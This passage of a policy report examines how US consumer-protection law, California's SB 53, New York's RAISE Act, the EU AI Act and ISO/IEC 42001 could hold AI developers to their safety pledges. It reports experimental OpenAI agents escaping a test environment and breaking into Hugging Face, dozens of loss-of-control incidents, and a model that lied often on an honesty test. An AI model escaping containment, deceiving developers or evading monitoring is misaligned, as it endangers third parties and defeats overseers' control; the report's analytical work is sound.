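Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, signs a pledge in 2027, stops testing its models in 2028 and still calls itself a signatory in 2029. The claim is literally true, because Larkfield did sign. The FTC would have to argue that reasonable consumers take "signatory" to mean a company that keeps the pledge. It would also need internal records to prove that Larkfield had stopped testing, and a pledge clear enough to show that stopping was a breach. The case would resemble Flo's more than Global Data Vault's.

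The FTC might also find it harder to show that the claim was material. People who use a fertility app care who sees their health data. For someone who pays for a chatbot to write emails, the choice of chatbot may not depend on whether its developer tests if it can help people make biological weapons, although strangers could suffer if those tests don't happen. The FTC could reply that it presumes express claims are material, especially claims about safety. Larkfield could answer that its pledge was addressed to governments and didn't affect what customers bought.

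An official register with annual renewal would help with the simplest cases, because each claim would have an expiry date and a journalist could refute a false one in minutes. But Safe Harbor had a register and annual renewal, and about one claim in seven was still false after 13 years. Someone would have to compare companies' websites with the register regularly and penalise companies that didn't correct false claims. The register would also not show whether a listed company had tested its models.

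The privacy programmes have two further features that AI pledges could copy. First, members receive the valuable right to import European data under the framework, and lose it if the Commerce Department removes them. Second, a company that leaves must return or delete the data it received as a member, protect the data in another approved way, or keep applying the principles to it and confirm this every year. An AI developer that withdraws from a voluntary pledge has no equivalent duty under the pledge for the models it built while it was a signatory.

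## AI product claims under US consumer-protection law

The FTC could refute most false Privacy Shield claims by checking a government list of members, but no list shows whether an AI product works as advertised, so the agency has to find a measurement or ask the seller for its evidence. Lawyers call exaggerated marketing of AI products "AI-washing". *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), an alert from the law firm DLA Piper, counts 13 such cases filed by the FTC between the start of 2024 and May 2026.

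### Evidence before the claim

Under the substantiation rule, an advertiser must have adequate evidence for a factual claim about a product before making it. Such a claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, so a seller without them misleads buyers even if the claim is true. How much evidence is adequate depends on the kind of claim, the harm if it is wrong and what experts in the field would accept, and a seller who says "laboratory tests show" must have those tests.

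Suppose Larkfield, the invented AI company, advertises on 1 June that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons. It first measures the rate on 1 July and gets 99%. The claim was true all along, but the FTC could treat the June advertisement as deceptive because Larkfield had no basis for the claim until July.

The rule partly solves the problem with the White House scorecard, where researchers could not tell whether a company that disclosed no practice had one. The FTC can demand a company's evidence for a claim, and if there is none, it has grounds for a case without having to establish the true figure.

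### Four cases

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in testing it correctly identified only 53% of AI-written texts that weren't academic. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model could reliably classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported the FTC's allegation that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face and had not built or trained it.

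The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading and that Workado lacked evidence for it. The proposed order required no payment. It barred Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence, and required it to post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. Workado also had to email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

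IntelliVision sold face-recognition software that it described as free of gender and racial bias. In a December 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, and that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. IntelliVision had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The FTC's order prohibits the company from misrepresenting accuracy or bias, and requires competent testing before it makes claims about either again.

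A claim of "no bias" is harder to test than one of "98 percent" accuracy because it has several reasonable meanings. A system could mistake two different people for the same person equally often in every group, yet fail more often to recognise the same person in one group. If a seller doesn't say which meaning it intends, the claim has to be true under all the reasonable ones.

The case against accessiBe, announced in January 2025, involved the claim most like a declaration of conformity with a set of principles among the four cases. The company said its plug-in could make any website conform to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that basic parts of customers' sites, such as menus, headings, tables and images, still failed the standard. It could show this because the guidelines set out testable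 criteria and the websites were public. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making the claim without evidence.

In May 2026, the FTC brought a case against CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms had told small businesses that AI would pick up relevant conversations through people's smart devices and use them to target local advertisements, and that the people had agreed to this. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were instead buying email lists from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup. The claim could be checked without an accuracy test, but someone had to find out what the firms were actually selling.

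The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total, including $880,000 from CMG. DLA Piper points out that without a settlement, the FTC could have sought refunds only through its slower process.

### What the 13 cases concern

DLA Piper doesn't list its 13 cases, but the following fit its count:

| What the FTC challenged | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Promised earnings from AI-assisted businesses | Air AI, Ascend Ecom, Click Profit, Empire Holdings Group, FBA Machine, Growth Cave | 6 |
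| What the product does | accessiBe, CMG, DoNotPay, Workado | 4 |
| Fairness or physical safety | Evolv, IntelliVision | 2 |
| Supplying a tool that could write fake reviews | Rytr | 1 |

Some cases could fit more than one row. Growth Cave's customers hoped to earn money from online courses, and DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) notes that the company also claimed its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of running one. Users still had to upload advertisements and set appointments by hand. A broader count would include cases against AI companies over other conduct. For example, Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million over misleading promises about cash advances, according to Kim, a lawyer at Covington.

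The largest judgments are in the cases about earnings claims. Air AI's proposed order carries an $18 million judgment, and FBA Machine's carries $15.7 million, partly suspended because the defendants could not pay. Sellers of business opportunities are often subject to specific FTC rules, which make it easier for the agency to recover money.

None of the 13 cases concerns a voluntary safety pledge. The two on fairness and safety are about how well equipment on sale performs. Evolv, for example, sold a scanner that it said would detect weapons at the doors of schools and stadiums. An August 2026 review of the FTC's AI enforcement, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), also describes no case about how a developer tests its models for catastrophic risks or when it will stop building them.

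### States and securities regulators

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer-protection laws. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously wrong statements) of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures.

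To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. It would also need a definition of "severe" that hospitals would accept.

Other states have challenged claims that a chatbot is safe. Utah, Texas and Arkansas sued Snap over its My AI chatbot, which the company had presented as safe and suitable for teenagers. The states alleged that the chatbot gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the states had modelled the suit on New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. California sued OpenAI separately a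 month later.

Securities law protects investors rather than customers. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025, the commission and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors did much of the work by hand.

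### Policy since 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews and other text. Under its previous leadership, the agency had alleged that Rytr gave users the means to deceive people, and the order had banned the company from offering a review-generating service.

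According to DiResta, the FTC later concluded that its complaint had not described a violation. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know users would break the law with it. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had made a similar argument in his dissent from the original case.

The change did not protect companies that make false claims about their own products. The FTC gave the Workado order final approval in August 2025, the month after the Action Plan came out, and brought the CMG case the following May, where it also accused the two smaller firms of supplying the means to deceive because they had given CMG misleading marketing material to use on its customers. The reasoning in Rytr would not protect a company that lied about keeping a safety pledge, because the false statement would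 be the company's own.

### The proposed statement on steering

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on AI systems whose makers steer the answers towards undisclosed aims. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the ban on deception to companies that market AI. The FTC reasons that these companies present their systems, explicitly or implicitly, as tools that try to do what the user asks as accurately as possible, so a company that secretly trains its system to put another objective first has misled its customers.

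The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". Errors caused by the technology's limits are not deceptive under this theory, but understating how often they occur could be. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the agency does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, though Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

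There is a reasonable case for the basic principle, because users usually can't tell from an answer whether someone has slanted it, and disclosure is a milder remedy than a ban. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, observes that the same reasoning would cover a chatbot that recommends products to benefit paying advertisers. America First Legal, a conservative group, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full", arguing that customers would not expect a system advertised as useful and reliable to favour liberal views.

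The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical. Opponents object first on free-speech grounds. In a joint comment, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) compare the policy to an agency telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, any paper with an undisclosed agenda must change its coverage or print a warning. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works for a false advertisement but is weaker when the agency has to judge an AI product's answers themselves to decide whether a company has distorted them.

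The evidence about what users expect is also thin. The three groups note that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data, and that companies make different promises in the advertisements it quotes. xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, adds that the main developers all warn users about errors. But users wouldn't learn from such a warning that a developer had deliberately steered its system.

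Critics also accuse the FTC of being politically selective. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* counted more than half a dozen references to Anthropic in the FTC's footnotes, many of them as examples of bias. The FTC did not mention Elon Musk's acknowledged interventions in Grok's answers.

The statement also responds to a presidential order of December 2025, which told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful outputs. The agency used Colorado's AI law as its main example. Moriarty and ICLE both find this part unconvincing, because a company could obey a state law without deceiving anyone by disclosing what it had changed.

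The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had not announced a final version of the policy statement by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind companies as a law does. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

### Is breaking a safety pledge deceptive?

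The basic argument for a deception case is that a developer publicly promised to take certain precautions, people bought its product partly because of that promise, and the developer didn't take them. The FTC would have to overcome four difficulties to make that case.

"We tested this model for dangerous abilities before release" is a statement of fact that can be checked against the test logs. "We will pause if a model reaches the threshold" states an intention, so it is false when made only if the company doesn't intend to pause or knows that it can't. Failing to perform a promised service can count as deception, but it isn't obvious that a customer who pays for a chatbot has also paid for a pause in research. The Federal Trade Commission would have a stronger case against a present-tense statement such as "we follow our safety framework", which the company in effect repeats for as long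 as it stays on the website.

Vague wording or a qualifier such as "as appropriate" could also defeat the case. ICLE argues that a court might dismiss even "truth-seeking" as an empty boast.

A company could argue that it never used its long technical framework, or a pledge it made to governments, to sell anything. Nike tried a similar defence when a Californian activist sued it over public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court ruled that such statements could count as commercial speech, even though Nike had made them in press releases and letters as part of a public debate. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

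The FTC's case would be much easier if the company had repeated the pledge on a product page or in answers to a buyer's questions. The FTC could not safely argue that selling an AI system implies that someone has tested it for safety. As Moriarty recounts, FTC staff made a similar argument in *International Harvester*, a case over tractors that could spray hot fuel, when they claimed that offering a product implies a basic level of safety. The commission rejected that theory because treating pure silence as deception would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

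**Whether it affected their choice.** Safety testing may not influence people who want a chatbot for everyday tasks. A business that builds the same model into its own products has more reason to care, because it may have to answer to its own customers, insurers and regulators. The FTC can protect businesses as consumers, and by DLA Piper's count, seven of the last eight AI-washing cases involved claims made to other businesses. The Snap cases suggest that parents are also buyers who care about safety. A promise to delay training a future model is harder to connect to any purchase, though it could matter to investors because a delay costs money.

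Whether a product claim is deceptive depends partly on whether it was false at the time. Suppose a company called Larkfield sincerely promises in March 2027 to test every model before release. In June 2028 it stops testing but leaves the promise on its product page until September. The statement was true when Larkfield made it and became false when the testing stopped. Customers who subscribed that summer after reading it have a good argument that Larkfield deceived them. Those who subscribed in 2027 would have to argue that Larkfield owed them the tests for as long as they kept paying.

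If Larkfield had deleted the promise on the day it stopped testing, even that summer's customers would have had no false statement to complain about. Deception law therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to promptly withdraw a pledge it has stopped honoring than to keep honoring it.

The promises that AI companies have already missed or rewritten would make difficult cases. Few customers could have relied on the deadline xAI missed. Google had an arguable reading of "public release", and OpenAI promised computing power to its own research team. Anthropic announced it was withdrawing its promise to pause. An enforcer would have a far stronger case against a company that told buyers it had run a named test on the model they were buying, when its records showed it had not.

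Even then, a first violation would usually lead to an order, not a fine. The FTC's leadership might also be reluctant to bring the case. When the agency referred its complaint against Snap to the Justice Department, Ferguson dissented, calling the complaint's use of the deception and unfairness law "wrong as a matter of statutory interpretation" and contrary to the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so it is unclear whether he would have the same objections to a case about a false statement of fact.

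## When a published safety framework becomes a legal duty

A deception case over a safety pledge would depend partly on showing that the pledge mattered to customers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that violates its framework breaks state law, whether or not the framework mattered to customers.

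### What SB 53 requires

The company still writes the framework itself. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using models internally. California doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law demands little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it, as quoted in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

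A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

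| Duty | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Review at least once a year | The text, apart from redactions |
| Explain a material change to it | Within 30 days | The new text and the reason |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers |
| Summarise the risks of internal use for the state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Nothing |
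| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 |

Under these deadlines, if Larkfield, the invented company, raised its limit just before launching a model that exceeded the old one, it would have to summarise the test result by launch day but could take up to 30 days to publish the higher limit. The attorney general could argue that the old published limit was still binding, and the statute doesn't settle whether it was.

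SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers added this exemption late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption covers only statements, not a failure to follow the framework. The size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

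Since most of the evidence is inside the companies, the law protects some of the people who can see it. A developer may not punish or silence employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. The protection excludes contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill, and doesn't mention reports to journalists.

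Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A customer, rival or campaign group that spots a breach can complain but can't collect a penalty.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and was treating it as High for cybersecurity, a level that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a High model as one that could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out.

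The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that its framework required at this level. These are precautions in case the model itself acts deceptively, sabotages research or hides what it can do. They are separate from the safeguards against criminals misusing the model, which OpenAI described at length.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity required these safeguards. It said it had meant that they were necessary only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a later version of the framework.

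OpenAI also disclosed that it monitored its internal use of the model after the fact, not in real time. This monitoring was not preventive enough for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI didn't claim to have met the full standard, so the dispute is mainly about whether the framework required the safeguards at all.

A LessWrong post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, interpreted the text before anyone had a stake in this model. It listed misalignment safeguards among the measures that a High cybersecurity rating triggered for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". The post supports the Midas Project's reading as the more natural one, but the "probably" also supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

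Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and its internal experts supported this conclusion, but it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

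If the case went to court, a judge would have to decide whether to read an ambiguous framework for or against the company that wrote it. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, though it does require courts to interpret the act itself liberally. If courts read ambiguity in the company's favour, the company could use its own unclear drafting as a defence.

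OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher objects that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

Gallagher describes a similar argument with Google that month. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". After Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February, the mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update,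 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model, but outsiders can't confirm this. SB 53 requires a report on any "substantially modified" model, and leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### Why the July break-in was not a reportable incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

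The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Two others, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, count only if someone dies or is physically injured. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, which is serious but far from catastrophic under the statute.

The remaining kind, which comes closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it, and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. One could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a test of hacking skill isn't a test of whether a model will deceive its own developer, but the state evidently did not think this was enough.

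The gap was partly deliberate. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. An event that shows a developer has lost control but injures nobody can therefore fall outside the reporting duty, which is unfortunate because the law is meant to give early warning of catastrophes.

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it proposed extending the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposed definition of this conduct would cover the July attack but could leave out an agent that damaged a system without reaching confidential data.

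### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use breaches of other statutes to show that a practice is unlawful, so Bonta could still rely on SB 53.

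Allegedly false statements about safety are central to the complaint. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He alleges that the company had in fact removed protections from experimental models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also accuses the company of failing to follow "its own internal policies". The nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to the public, regardless of what the company said about it.

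OpenAI's assurances concerned its existing practices, so investigators can check them against test logs and alerts. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No scorecard could have found the higher figure. The difference doesn't prove deception, because OpenAI may have had no duty to publish every incident and the two counts may use different definitions. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

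OpenAI rejects this account of its conduct. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July, and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The presence of the same problem at other laboratories may bear on whether OpenAI was careless, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company's assurances were untrue.

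Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money to people who lost it and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times that amount, but SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. An order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the money. At the start of December, the case was about two weeks old and Bonta's claims were still allegations.

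Private groups are suing under the same law. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants and ask for court orders. Suing under this law avoids SB 53's restriction on who may seek penalties. But private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

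### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million, as in California, and the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, but the shorter deadline helps only if an event qualifies as an incident. New York has also opened a register of the developers the law covers.

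The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever a company has promised. One way to meet them is to follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter specifies what signatories must put in a framework and requires them to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each model.

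The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. Mistral signed, though it never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. The code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce risks, so the AI Office may hold a framework that the public has never seen.

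Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and the act requires it to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta, which has not signed, has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, obtain access to a model and have independent experts evaluate it. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can also be fined for supplying misleading information or refusing access. For models that were on the market before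 August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

### Do these laws make frameworks vaguer?

When a state can fine a company for breaking its safety framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to write one that is hard to break. In August 2025, xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. Under a law like it, an enforcer would have had a simple case because the framework set a numerical limit, but almost no case if xAI had only promised to "consider honesty before deployment."

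Anthropic's documents are the best evidence that companies respond in this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher reports that the compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The binding document therefore contained fewer of the detailed commitments, which stayed in the voluntary policy. Gallagher's organisation campaigns against weak commitments, but nobody disputes that the two documents exist.

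Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its official framework protects Anthropic less than it might seem. SB 53's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, not only what it says about its official framework. Anthropic could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow its voluntary policy. It would face less legal risk if it failed to follow the policy but made no misleading claim about it.

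OpenAI's April 2025 framework seemed to require misalignment safeguards for any model rated High for cybersecurity. After the first allegation under SB 53, OpenAI promised wording that would require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. The new wording would be clearer, but it would cover fewer models, and OpenAI can't yet measure long-range autonomy well.

But frameworks were vague before any of these laws applied to them. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions the framework required and which it only allowed or encouraged. They published the paper, whose title states their conclusion, in the month California enacted SB 53. Competition also explains some of the weakening. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous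 amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. That pressure came from the prospect of a costly slowdown. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy, not from the legally binding document.

The small penalty is another reason to doubt that the law caused much of this. Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. If so, it also gives that company little reason to rewrite its framework. Investigations and lawsuits probably worry companies more than the fine does. California's case against OpenAI may therefore change how developers write about safety more than SB 53 has, and it gives them a reason to be careful in blog posts as well as in frameworks.

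One remedy is for someone else to write the minimum standard. Gallagher proposes a body like the one that sets American accounting rules, in which experts write the standards under a regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, says SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to identify the best practices. Both could be right about different parts of a framework. A legislature could require every company to name its test for biological weapons, state a pass mark and give notice before lowering it, without having to choose the right test itself.

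## ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI management systems

SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it wrote, but doesn't provide for an independent audit to confirm that it does. Certification does include an independent audit, though against a published standard. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI). A company can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard and issue a certificate.

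The certificate covers the management system, not the AI itself. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certified company has satisfied an auditor that it assesses risks, makes named people responsible and checks its own work. Its models could still be dangerous, because the standard sets no limit on their capabilities.

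### What the company decides for itself

The company decides most of what its AI management system contains. According to the standard (ISO, 2023), it begins by setting the system's scope. If the scope includes only one division, the requirements apply only to that division.

Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, and assesses what its AI could do to the company itself, to individuals and to society. It also has to consider foreseeable misuse, audit itself and have management review the results.

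An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures for reducing risk, such as defining who is responsible for what. The company writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and justifies including or excluding each one. It can exclude a control that its own risk assessment found unnecessary, and it can add controls of its own. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts any remaining risk.

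Larkfield, the invented company, raised its limit from 20 dangerous answers to 30 the day after its model gave 27. It could probably do the same while certified to ISO/IEC 42001, because the limit is one of its own risk criteria. An auditor could ask who approved the change, whether Larkfield recorded it and whether it fits the company's AI policy. If Larkfield had good answers, the auditor would have no grounds in the standard for insisting on 20.

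### The audit

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, which divides the initial audit into two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and examine records, usually on site, to see whether the company does what its documents describe. The company must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate, but the certifier can accept a plan to correct a minor one.

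Auditors look at a sample of the records. Suppose that Larkfield changed its models 200 times last year and skipped the required assessment for ten of those changes. An auditor who picks ten changes at random will probably miss the problem:

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × (181/191) ≈ 0.59

The auditors would have a 59% chance of seeing only changes that Larkfield assessed properly. With a sample of 50 changes, the chance falls to about 5%, so how thorough an audit is depends heavily on how much time the auditors have. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, that time depends mainly on how many people work on the company's AI.

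A certificate published by the Danish company Auditdata (2026) shows the usual timetable. The company dated its statement of applicability 12 March 2026, the last on-site audit took place on 2 April, and the certifier made its decision a week later. The first surveillance audit, which checks whether the system is still working, is due by 9 April 2027. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page describes the same cycle, with a three-year certificate and annual audits.

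Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that it completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings". This means the auditors found no failure in what they examined, but the public can't see how much they examined.

### Who certifies the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so national accreditation bodies assess certifiers. ANAB does this in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands. DQS, a German certifier, says its ANAB accreditation confirms that it meets criteria for competence, impartiality and consistent auditing. The International Accreditation Forum has 99 accreditation bodies as members and runs arrangements under which they recognise one another's work.

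Accreditation bodies at first had no AI-specific standard for judging certifiers. ISO and IEC published one, ISO/IEC 42006, only in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for companies. According to ISO (2025), the new standard adds to the general rules for certifiers because auditing an AI company takes specialised knowledge.

The final draft, from ISO (2025), requires a certifier to define what its auditors need to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's line of business. The certifier may not both certify a client and advise it on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The contents list of the published text, from ISO (2025), also includes sections on conflicts of interest, audit time, sampling across several sites, and suspending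 or withdrawing certificates.

Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) traces how accreditation developed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
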